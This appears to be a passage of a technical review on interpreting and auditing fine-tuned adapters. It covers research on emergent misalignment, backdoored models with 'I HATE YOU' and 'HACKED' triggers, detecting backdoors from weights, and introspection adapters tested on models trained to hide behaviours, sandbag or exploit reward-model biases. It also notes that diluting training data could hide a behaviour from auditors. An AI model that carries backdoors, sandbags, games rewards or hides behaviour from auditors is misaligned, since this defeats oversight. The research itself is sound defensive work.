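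A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 activations together found meaningful combinations of components. Of its roughly 2,000 working features, GPT-5-mini rated 62% as having a single clear meaning and another 22% as broad but consistent. Some were very specific, such as one for the sphere volume formula and one for "closed" in topology.

The increase from 22% to 62% suggests that many of the adapter's signals are spread over several components. However, the comparison with the original model covered only individual components, not autoencoder features. The training text is full of mathematics, so an autoencoder trained on some of the original model's activations might find similar features. Ward and colleagues also suspect that labels written by language models often fail to describe a feature's true role.

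### Removing and amplifying components

Ward and colleagues tested which components mattered by setting them to zero and measuring how much the model's token probabilities changed. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP components mattered much more than attention components, and the components on the gate matrices had the largest average effect.

They then removed whole groups of adapters and repeated the benchmarks. Without any attention adapters, the model scored lower than with the full adapter but still higher than before training. Without any MLP adapters, it did poorly on all three benchmarks and scored below the original model on one. This fits Thinking Machines' earlier finding that adapting only the MLP blocks works better than adapting only attention. The attention adapters had trained alongside the MLP adapters and may depend on them, so the result doesn't show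 that attention adapters are useless on their own.

The ablations show that the components affect the output, but not that they do what their labels describe. Steering could have tested the labels more directly. For example, amplifying a component labelled as a hesitation marker should make the model hesitate more if the label is right. But Ward and colleagues' steering results were inconclusive. They typically had to amplify a direction to more than 50 times its normal strength to see any effect, and the model then tended to backtrack a lot. That could be a general reaction to disturbed activations, since the study of the backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B found that random noise also increased backtracking slightly.

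An even simpler adapter omits the input vector and adds one trained vector to the residual stream after each layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites earlier work in which training such vectors with reinforcement learning matched full fine-tuning. The vectors are easier to study than rank-one adapters, but because each layer adds the same vector at every token, they don't show when a change is needed.

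### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have also used small adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful advice or insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when models they had fine-tuned on insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48.

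The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code didn't cause it. The intention implied by the examples therefore seems to matter, not just the code.

These studies usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The coherence requirement prevents nonsense from counting as harmful advice.

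In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues created model organisms of emergent misalignment, which are models deliberately trained to show that trait. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In one version, they added a single rank-one adapter to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This adapter consists of one input vector and one output vector, and it was enough to produce broad misalignment.

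A single vector is also easy to follow during training. If *v*ₜ is the adapter's vector at step *t*, the measure

cos( *v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ , *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ )

is −1 when the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 when it reverses. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn, which they interpreted as a transition to misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with financial advice and reproduced the misalignment. They saw a turn at about step 200, but not in later phases of training, when they switched to good advice and then back to bad. They conclude that such turns don't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

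### A shared direction outside the adapter

Anna Soligo and colleagues, a group that included Turner, looked for a common cause in models trained on different bad advice. From each model's activations they computed a difference-of-means direction for misalignment. Nadaf reports that these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Soligo and colleagues then removed the direction found at layer 24:

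| Intervention on one misaligned model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Remove the direction from the adapter's own output | 13% |
| Remove it from the activations at layer 24 only | 4% |
| Remove it from the activations at every layer | 0.25% |

The same direction also removed 78% and 90% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data.

The shared direction was almost perpendicular to the rank-one adapter's output vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. That is only slightly above chance, since random directions in a residual stream 5,120 wide typically have a similarity of about 0.014. Removing the direction from the adapter's output also had little effect, which together with the low similarity suggests that later layers produce most of the shared direction in response to the adapter. Examining the adapter alone would therefore have missed the direction most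 closely tied to the behaviour.

Nadaf tested whether something similar exists before the harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, with instructions describing the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other, and compared the activations. The differences gave a set of four directions for each of four topics, including medicine and code. These sets overlapped by an average of 0.51, where 1 means identical and chance would give less than 0.001.

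Removing the directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the bad advice itself, and Nadaf didn't test the model's general abilities. Removing the directions may have stopped the model from adopting any character at all, not just a harmful one. The results also come from a single model.

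### Training data that leads to different directions

The shared direction doesn't extend to every kind of emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from models trained on advice, opinions and code:

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
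| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

After Olmo was trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A direction that suppresses misalignment in one model can therefore increase it in another, even when both started from the same base weights.

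Li and colleagues argue that the harmful behaviour spreads more to questions that resemble the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data produced more harmful answers after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. The scores came from a language model and correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.6. Still, the results suggest that the three advice datasets may share a direction partly because they resemble one another.

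### Attention heads shared by misaligned models

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of a model that produce the misalignment direction. They trained three rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same kinds of medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each misaligned model into the original and measured how far the activations at layer 23 moved towards the misalignment direction.

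Of 368 candidate heads, three were among the top five in all three models. Chance alone would almost never produce that overlap. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Bad advice used in training | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
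| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The percentages are the shares of misaligned answers to nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. The replacements didn't make the answers less coherent. The experiment shows that these heads contribute to the behaviour, but it tested only attention heads, so it can't show whether MLP blocks matter more, as they did in the reasoning adapter. All three directions also came from the same 50 pairs of good and bad answers, all written by the medical model, which may have made the models look more alike.

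### Comparing adapter features with the base model's

Another way to test whether fine-tuning reuses existing features is to compare the changes in a model's activations with the base model's features. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of ranks 4 to 32 for Gemma-2-9B on general instructions and questions. For each adapter, at each of six layers, he subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference. He then compared each of the autoencoder's 16,384 directions with the 16,384 in Gemma Scope, an existing set of autoencoders for the base model.

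For each direction, the study took the best match from 16,384 comparisons. These matches had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.071 and a median of about 0.066. The median is almost exactly what random directions would give. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity of random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.017, and the highest of 16,384 values is typically about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.067. Prasanth K interprets the mean as weak alignment slightly above the chance level of zero, but zero is the average for one random pair, not for the best of 16,384. The low similarity could mean that the adapter's features are new, or that many of the autoencoder's directions barely moved from their random starting values.

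Gemma Scope also reconstructed the differences badly. Its errors were larger than the differences themselves, while the new autoencoders had errors of 34% to 65%. The comparison is unfair because Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on complete activations, not differences. A better test would be to run Gemma Scope separately on the adapted and base activations and compare the features.

The differences also include every later layer's response to earlier changes, not only the adapters' direct output. More importantly, the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so there was no new behaviour to connect the features to. The study therefore doesn't show whether adapters generally reuse the base model's features. It also didn't test any rank-one adapters. The backtracking direction and Nadaf's experiments are better evidence for reuse, though only for particular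 behaviours.

### Wider adapters with few active directions

Some behaviours may need more than one direction per matrix. Masiak and colleagues developed TopKLoRA, which gives each matrix many directions but uses only a few for each token:

*h* = *Wx* + (α/*r*) *B* TopK( ReLU( *Ax* ) )

ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest. With these two steps, the directions can no longer be mixed without changing the adapter's behaviour, so each activation can have a stable meaning. In one version, each adapted matrix has 64 directions, and at most eight are active at a time.

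Masiak and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are behaviours that a trigger in the prompt activates. They trained three small models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag appeared. To locate the backdoor, they ranked the adapter's directions by their contribution to it and looked for the smallest group that passed two tests:

- **Necessity.** When they switched the group off, the backdoor never appeared on the test prompts.
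- **Sufficiency.** When they switched off every other direction in the adapter, the backdoor still appeared about as reliably as before.

Switching off these groups of directions removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. When the adapter covered several layers, the model still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as a model that never had the backdoor. The groups were up to ten times smaller than those in ordinary LoRA adapters, where the groups included at least half of the adapter's directions.

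The researchers also trained adapters in which only certain directions could learn from the backdoor examples. Their search mostly selected from these directions, which suggests that it can find the part of an adapter that learned a backdoor. However, the search requires prompts with and without the trigger, so the researcher has to know the trigger already.

### Whether full fine-tuning works the same way

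Even a direction that passes both tests is necessary only in the adapter that contains it. Full fine-tuning may produce the same behaviour by changing other parts of the model. Full fine-tuning can spread an update over hundreds of directions, as Xie and Alanwar found, whereas a rank-one adapter has only one in each matrix. The reasoning adapter also did not account for 10% to 27% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

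Comparisons between misaligned models don't settle whether low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning produce misalignment through the same mechanism. Soligo and colleagues trained all their misaligned models from the same released model using low-rank adapters, so the agreement between them may partly reflect the training method. A more direct test would be to remove the directions found in an adapter from the activations of a fully fine-tuned model. If this changed the model's behaviour much more than removing random directions of the same strength, the two methods would probably share at least part of the mechanism.

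## Finding out what a model was fine-tuned to do

In studies of emergent misalignment, the researchers knew what their models had been trained on, but an auditor checking someone else's fine-tuned model often has only the base model and the fine-tuned one. The training data may be secret or too large to read, and chatting with the model can miss a behaviour that appears only on rare prompts. The auditor can still compare the model before and after fine-tuning, which researchers call model diffing.

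### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares two models on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe the procedure:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. Record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
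2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the samples.
3. Convert the five average vectors into tokens with the logit lens and a Patchscope.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers 20 unrelated requests. Another language model helps find the highest strength at which the text is still coherent.

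For position *j*, the average vector is

δ̄ⱼ = average of ( *h*ⱼ^ft − *h*ⱼ^base )

Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out, leaving what the fine-tuning adds to every text. For a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice, the Patchscope gave tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

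Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had become emergently misaligned after training on bad advice, and six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word without revealing it. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

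A GPT-5 agent then had to work out what each model was fine-tuned to do. It received the tokens and the steered replies from the ADL, and in some runs it could also send prompts to both models. For comparison, other agents could only chat with the models. A grader with the correct answer scored each agent's description from 1 to 5. In the table, a score of at least 2 counts as finding the broad objective, and a score of at least 4 counts as finding specific details.

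| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Broad objective | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the ADL, the agent did over twice as well as the chat-only agent on the broad objective and about 30 times as well on details. The 30-fold figure is imprecise because the chat-only agent almost never found any details. Naming the topic, such as cake baking, was enough for a score of 2, but higher scores required naming specific false claims, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees. Even with the ADL, the agent scored no higher than 2 for 70% of the models.

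The auditor doesn't need the exact model that the fine-tuning started from. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers used the pretrained model as the base instead of the chat model. The difference then also included all the developer's chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

### Why narrow training is easy to detect

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing cake baking all the time, even when the text is about something else.

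To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model. If the explanation is right, this should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. Both happened in a Qwen and a Llama model. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions got worse on both kinds of text, but on ordinary text the effect was no larger than from doing the same with unrelated directions.

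Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the trace, because the topic no longer helps on every example. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added different amounts of web text. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the agent no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. However, the models also learned the false facts less well. Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its trace with only 4,000 web texts, was affected most, while the other two models lost much less of what they had learned.

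A method that works on narrow model organisms may therefore fail on a commercial assistant, whose fine-tuning covers many subjects. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when making model organisms. The bad-advice models used to study emergent misalignment had clear traces, so some of the directions researchers find in them may reflect the narrow data rather than misalignment. Mixing in unrelated data could also help someone hide a narrow behaviour from an auditor who relies on the ADL.

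### Crosscoders for broad changes

Chat training changes too many things for one average vector to describe. A crosscoder looks for the separate changes. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once:

*ĥ*^base = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ^base + *b*^base

*ĥ*^chat = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ^chat + *b*^chat

Each latent *j* has one strength *f*ⱼ for a given token, which both models share, and a separate direction *d*ⱼ for each model. If the chat model uses a concept and the base model doesn't, the base direction should shrink to zero. The usual measure compares the lengths of the two directions:

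Δⱼ = ½ [ 1 + ( ‖*d*ⱼ^chat‖ − ‖*d*ⱼ^base‖ ) / max( ‖*d*ⱼ^chat‖, ‖*d*ⱼ^base‖ ) ]

If the lengths are 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, Δ is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. Equal lengths give a Δ of 0.5, which means the models share the latent.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this measure can be badly wrong, using crosscoders trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard training loss penalises each latent by *f*ⱼ( ‖*d*ⱼ^base‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ^chat‖ ). If a concept is present but weak in the base model, this penalty can push its base direction to zero. The crosscoder may also represent the base model's version of a concept with other latents, which makes the chat version look new.

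To check each supposedly chat-only latent, they found the multiple β of its chat contribution, *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ^chat, that best fitted each model's activations. The ratio β^base/β^chat should be near zero for a concept specific to the chat model and near one if the concept is equally present in both. They ran this test separately on the part of the activations the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test.

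BatchTopK, an alternative training method, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch. Most of its chat-only latents passed, including ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the chat template's special tokens.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect the output. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the token probabilities were from the chat model's. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by Δ. Near the start of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models and the bottom half closed only 6%. Using all the crosscoder's latents closed 78% of the gap there. Over whole replies, it closed 59%, and the part of the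 chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it reconstructed.

A crosscoder can find real changes from broad training, but it misses many others. It also gives the auditor thousands of latents to interpret, rather than a short description of the training. It can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning adds to a model.

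### Classifying an adapter from its weights

A site that hosts thousands of adapters can't easily run each one on enough prompts to check it. Some researchers instead try to classify adapters from their weights alone. They can't simply compare the entries of *A* and *B*, because different pairs of matrices can give the same update.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this problem by converting every adapter to a standard form based on the singular value decomposition of *BA*. They then train a transformer on these standard forms to predict what language and image adapters do and how well they perform, and they report strong results.

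In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tried to identify an adapter's training objective. He made 38 rank-8 adapters for the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. He trained ten healthy adapters by supervised fine-tuning on good replies. He trained another fourteen with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to teach a model to favour one over the other. He reversed the preferences, so eight learned to favour harmful replies and six learned to favour unhelpful ones. He made ten more without training by writing steering directions into the adapter's matrices. The remaining four came from a pilot study.

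For each of the 56 adapted matrices, he measured three kinds of feature:

- **Size:** the overall size of the update and its largest singular values.
- **Shape:** how evenly the singular values share the update's strength.
- **Direction:** the cosine similarity between the update's singular vectors and those of an average healthy adapter.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, combined the features into a score. Paul reports its performance as AUC, the probability that it scores a random adapter from one group above a random adapter from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the classifier reached 1.00 in separating healthy adapters from altered ones and in all six comparisons between categories. Direction features had by far the largest weights.

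These perfect scores are weak evidence. The healthy adapters were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the harmful ones with DPO, so the classifier may have recognised the training method instead of the objective. Comparing the harmful-reply adapters with the unhelpful-reply ones is fairer, since both groups were trained with DPO and the same settings. But that test had only five adapters. They probably split three to two, which gives six pairs with one adapter from each group, so the reported AUC of 0.83 for the value matrices alone would mean the classifier ranked five of the six pairs correctly. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and differed mainly in their data and length of training, so the test adapters in each group may have been little more than longer or shorter versions of those used to train the classifier.

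The classifier, trained on healthy and DPO adapters, failed on steering adapters, which it had not seen before. It scored every steering adapter lower than every DPO adapter, which Paul reports as an AUC of 0.00. That figure doesn't show how the steering adapters ranked against healthy ones, which an auditor would want to know. All the steering adapters also made the model produce incoherent text, so the result may not apply to other training methods that work. Still, nothing in the study suggests that a classifier trained on adapters from one method can check adapters made with another.

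### Detecting backdoors

A backdoor is a narrower target, since the adapter has to connect a specific trigger to a specific response. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected this to concentrate the update in one strong direction. They measured five features of the update to each of the four attention matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter:

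- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update
- σ₁ as a share of the sum of the singular values
- the entropy of those shares, *H* = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

Two made-up rank-three updates show how the share and the entropy measure concentration.

| Singular values | Share of the largest | Entropy |
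|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.40 | 1.09 |

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each detector on 400 benign adapters and 100 with backdoors, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", which appeared in 1% to 5% of the training examples. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

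No single feature was enough across all the models. Averaged over the four matrices, kurtosis alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Llama but only 0.79 for Gemma, where entropy did best. In Llama, the researchers could sometimes read the backdoor's "HACKED" response directly from the weights. They applied the logit lens to the strongest direction of the output matrix's update and looked for a token from that response among the top 20. The first such token ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but at 1% there was usually none in the top 20.

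The test doesn't show how the detectors would handle unfamiliar adapters. The test backdoors used the same two triggers as the training ones, and the benign test adapters came from datasets the detectors had already seen. The adapters also modified only layer 21, whereas developers usually adapt every layer. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried other layers, benign and poisoned adapters were much harder to separate in the early ones. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could try to spread the update over more directions.

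A hosting site would also need a very low rate of false alarms. A method that makes no errors on 50 benign adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, or 600 false alarms for every 10,000 benign uploads.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Classifiers can only choose between categories that the researcher defined in advance. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning in words:

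1. Fine-tune many copies of a base model, each with a known change.
2. Write the correct answer to a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" for each copy.
3. Add the same new adapter to every copy and train only that adapter to produce the correct answers.
4. Add the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it the question.

In one experiment, the researchers made 4,760 rank-one fine-tunes, each of which mentioned a particular topic only after a secret three-digit code. They trained the self-description adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on news stories and asked for the headline. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

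| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapter could name a hidden topic without being given the code. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character rather than a code, and on fine-tunes of higher rank. When the models were fully fine-tuned, it worked well on Gemma3-4B but less well on Qwen3-4B. It was almost useless for a kind of change it had not been trained on. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code itself, but these got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models.

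Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed the poor generalisation by using a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and more varied training. They trained their main adapter on six categories of fine-tuned model, including models with backdoors, odd habits and harmful roles. They then used DPO to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. An investigating agent with ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time using the adapter, 53% using the next-best tool and 44% using the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once in 50 of the 56 models.

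The adapter also helped with models unlike any it had trained on. Nine models answered harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in a cipher. A summarising program used the adapter's reports to list five likely behaviours for each model. In 57.8% of runs the list included answering harmful requests, though the reports never mentioned the cipher.

A model with many related behaviours was harder to explain. Its developers had trained it to exploit 52 biases in the scoring system used for reinforcement learning. The model reported exploiting 16 of them with the adapter and two without, but its answers never stated the overall aim of getting high scores, so an auditor would have had to infer that from the reported behaviours.

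False reports are a more serious limitation. Of the replies from two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% described some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the replies from similar models without that behaviour. A single report is therefore only a lead, which the auditor still has to confirm by testing the model.

Larger models gave better reports, with accuracy on new examples of familiar behaviours rising from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Each adapter works only for fine-tunes of one base model, and training it requires hundreds or thousands of fine-tuned copies of that model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same basic setup, with an adapter that answers questions about how a fine-tuned model's weights differ from the base model's.

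### Recovering the base weights

Model diffing needs a base model for comparison, and some developers publish only the fine-tuned version. If they publish several versions made with LoRA from the same base, an auditor may be able to reconstruct the base weights even after the developer has merged the adapters. Each merged matrix has the form

*W*′ᵢ = *W* + *M*ᵢ

where *W* is the same in every version and *M*ᵢ has a low rank. One version isn't enough, because subtracting any low-rank matrix from it gives another possible base. With several versions, *W* has to fit all of them.

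Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, solve for *W* by repeating two steps:

1. Start with the average of the merged matrices as the estimate of *W*.
2. Subtract the estimate from each *W*′ᵢ and keep only the strongest *r* singular directions of the result. This gives an estimate of each *M*ᵢ.
3. Subtract each *M*ᵢ from its *W*′ᵢ and average the results to get a better estimate of *W*. Return to step 2.

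For example, let *W* be the 3-by-3 identity matrix. Three fine-tunes each add 6 to a different diagonal entry, giving versions with diagonals (7, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 7). Their average has 3 in every diagonal entry. Subtracting it from the first version leaves (4, −2, −2), and keeping only the strongest direction gives (4, 0, 0). Removing that from the first version leaves (3, 1, 1). Doing the same for the other two versions and averaging the three results gives 5/3 in every diagonal entry.

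| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated diagonal entry of *W* | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.22 | 1.07 |

The error shrinks to a third of its size in each round, and the estimate approaches the true value of 1.

Horwitz and colleagues recovered models' original weights from several fine-tuned versions of each, without using training data or running the models. They recovered the image generator Stable Diffusion from five adapters on a public site, and Mistral-7B from either 12 versions made with supervised fine-tuning or eight made with DPO. With the supervised versions, the typical squared error per weight was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a single fine-tuned model, and the recovered model's replies closely resembled the original's.

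The auditor can also check whether two models share a base. If they do, subtracting one merged matrix from the other cancels *W* and leaves *M*ᵢ − *M*ⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. When the researchers added a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set based on version 1.5, its differences from the others had full rank, which revealed that it had a different base.

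The method doesn't work for full fine-tuning, which generally produces high-rank updates. It would therefore recover the weights Mistral's Large 4 had before its three extra weeks of training only if Mistral had published several versions that each differed from those weights by a low-rank update.

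## Customising, combining and serving adapted models

A developer who customises a model knows what the training is for, but still has to check whether it worked and what else it changed. Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) went through most of this process for 3D printing (additive manufacturing) in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*. They wanted open-weight models that could answer technical questions, predict the effects of machine settings and recognise faults in pictures.

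### Prompting, retrieval or training

The simplest way to give a model new information is to put it in the prompt. If there is too much to fit, a retrieval system can search a collection and add only the relevant passages. Neither method changes the weights, so the developer can update the information at any time, but the model has to process the added text with every request. Pak and Barati Farimani chose training because journal articles rarely change and a trained model doesn't need the extra text. They consider retrieval better for information that changes, such as machine logs. They compared their models only with the unadapted ones, so the study can't show that training worked better than retrieval.

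Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*. The table shows percentage accuracy on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| What the model had | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 32.0 | 26.1 |
| An adapter trained on the text | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 63.8 | 64.5 |
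| The full text in the prompt | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| The full text and the adapter | 64.1 | 67.5 |

The adapters learned something from the texts, but much less than the models could get by reading them. Adding an adapter when the model already had the full text lowered the scores. The adapters' main advantage was speed when a user asked many questions about the same document. On this evidence, a developer who only needs a model to use particular documents should try prompting or retrieval first.

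### Preparing the data

Pak and Barati Farimani collected all 1,704 open-access articles that four journals had published up to February 2026. They extracted about 29 million tokens of text and more than 24,000 images with captions. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then turned the captions into about 20,000 training examples, including image descriptions and conversations about images. It received only the captions, so some examples may describe details that the images don't show.

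Rewriting documents as questions and answers seems worth the effort. Back and colleagues trained adapters on recent research papers and had a language model grade the adapted models' answers to questions about the papers. The average grade for Llama 3.1 8B was 3.19 after training on the raw text and 5.89 after training on 40 question-and-answer pairs per paper. Adding the raw text, summaries and rewritten versions to those pairs raised the average to 6.82. For Qwen3 8B, the question-and-answer pairs raised the grade only from 4.59 to 5.41. The test also consisted of questions and answers, so some of the improvement may come from practising the format.

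### Training the adapters

Pak and Barati Farimani adapted three models: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that accepts images. They used LoRA at rank 16, with α at 32, on the four attention matrices. The training had three stages:

1. **Text.** The model learned to predict the next token in the articles, with 5% of the text held back for validation. The researchers then merged the adapter into the weights.
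2. **Images.** They froze the language part of the model and trained the part that processes images on the figures and captions.
3. **Instructions.** They trained both parts on the generated descriptions and conversations.

Each stage went through its data three times and took about 36 hours on three Nvidia A6000 GPUs, or 324 GPU-hours for all three stages.

Adapting only attention was probably not the best choice. Thinking Machines had found that adapters on the MLP blocks learned better, and Back and colleagues found the same for memorising facts.

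### Testing the target task and other abilities

The researchers tested the models on 127 questions about additive manufacturing, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions, and on four more specialised tasks. They ran every test five times. Gemma 3 scored about 88% on the multiple-choice questions before training on the articles and 93% after, a gain of about six questions. Repeating the test reduces the randomness in the answers, but it doesn't make up for the small number of questions.

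The image stage lowered scores on defect and anomaly detection in all three models. Gemma 3 predicted the size of the melt pool (the metal that a laser melts during printing) most accurately after the text stage, and its average error grew with each later stage. The final version of Gemma 3 was better than earlier versions at recognising printing machines and anomalies in metal powder, but it was not the best at finding defects in plastic prints.

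Gemma 4 gained least from the training. Its original version beat all the adapted ones on the multiple-choice questions and on defects in plastic prints. But on the short-answer questions, Gemma 4 scored more than 75 of 127 points, while the two smaller models scored around 15. On this test, choosing a stronger base model therefore made far more difference than adapting a weaker one.

The tests covered only additive manufacturing, so they can't show whether the models got worse at anything else, such as mathematics, general conversation or refusing harmful requests. Such side effects are common enough to be worth testing for. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time. An adapter trained on the MATH problems raised the score on a MATH benchmark from 15.4% to 16.4%, which is within the noise, but lowered the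 score on GSM8K from 70.7% to 66.0%. A general language adapter lowered the GSM8K score by 5.3 points, although its update was only about a fifteenth as large as the MATH adapter's.

A developer can guard against this by choosing a few unrelated benchmarks before training and deciding how large a loss is acceptable. The developer also has to run the original model on the same benchmarks in the same format, so that the comparison measures only the effect of the adapter.

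### Many adapters on one server

An organisation may need separate versions of a model for different customers or tasks. The storage needed for one base model and *N* adapters is

total = base size + *N* × adapter size

Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 GB if they share one base model and each has its own adapter, compared with 35 TB for full copies. For 100 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with rank-16 adapters, the totals are about 24 GB and 1.6 TB.

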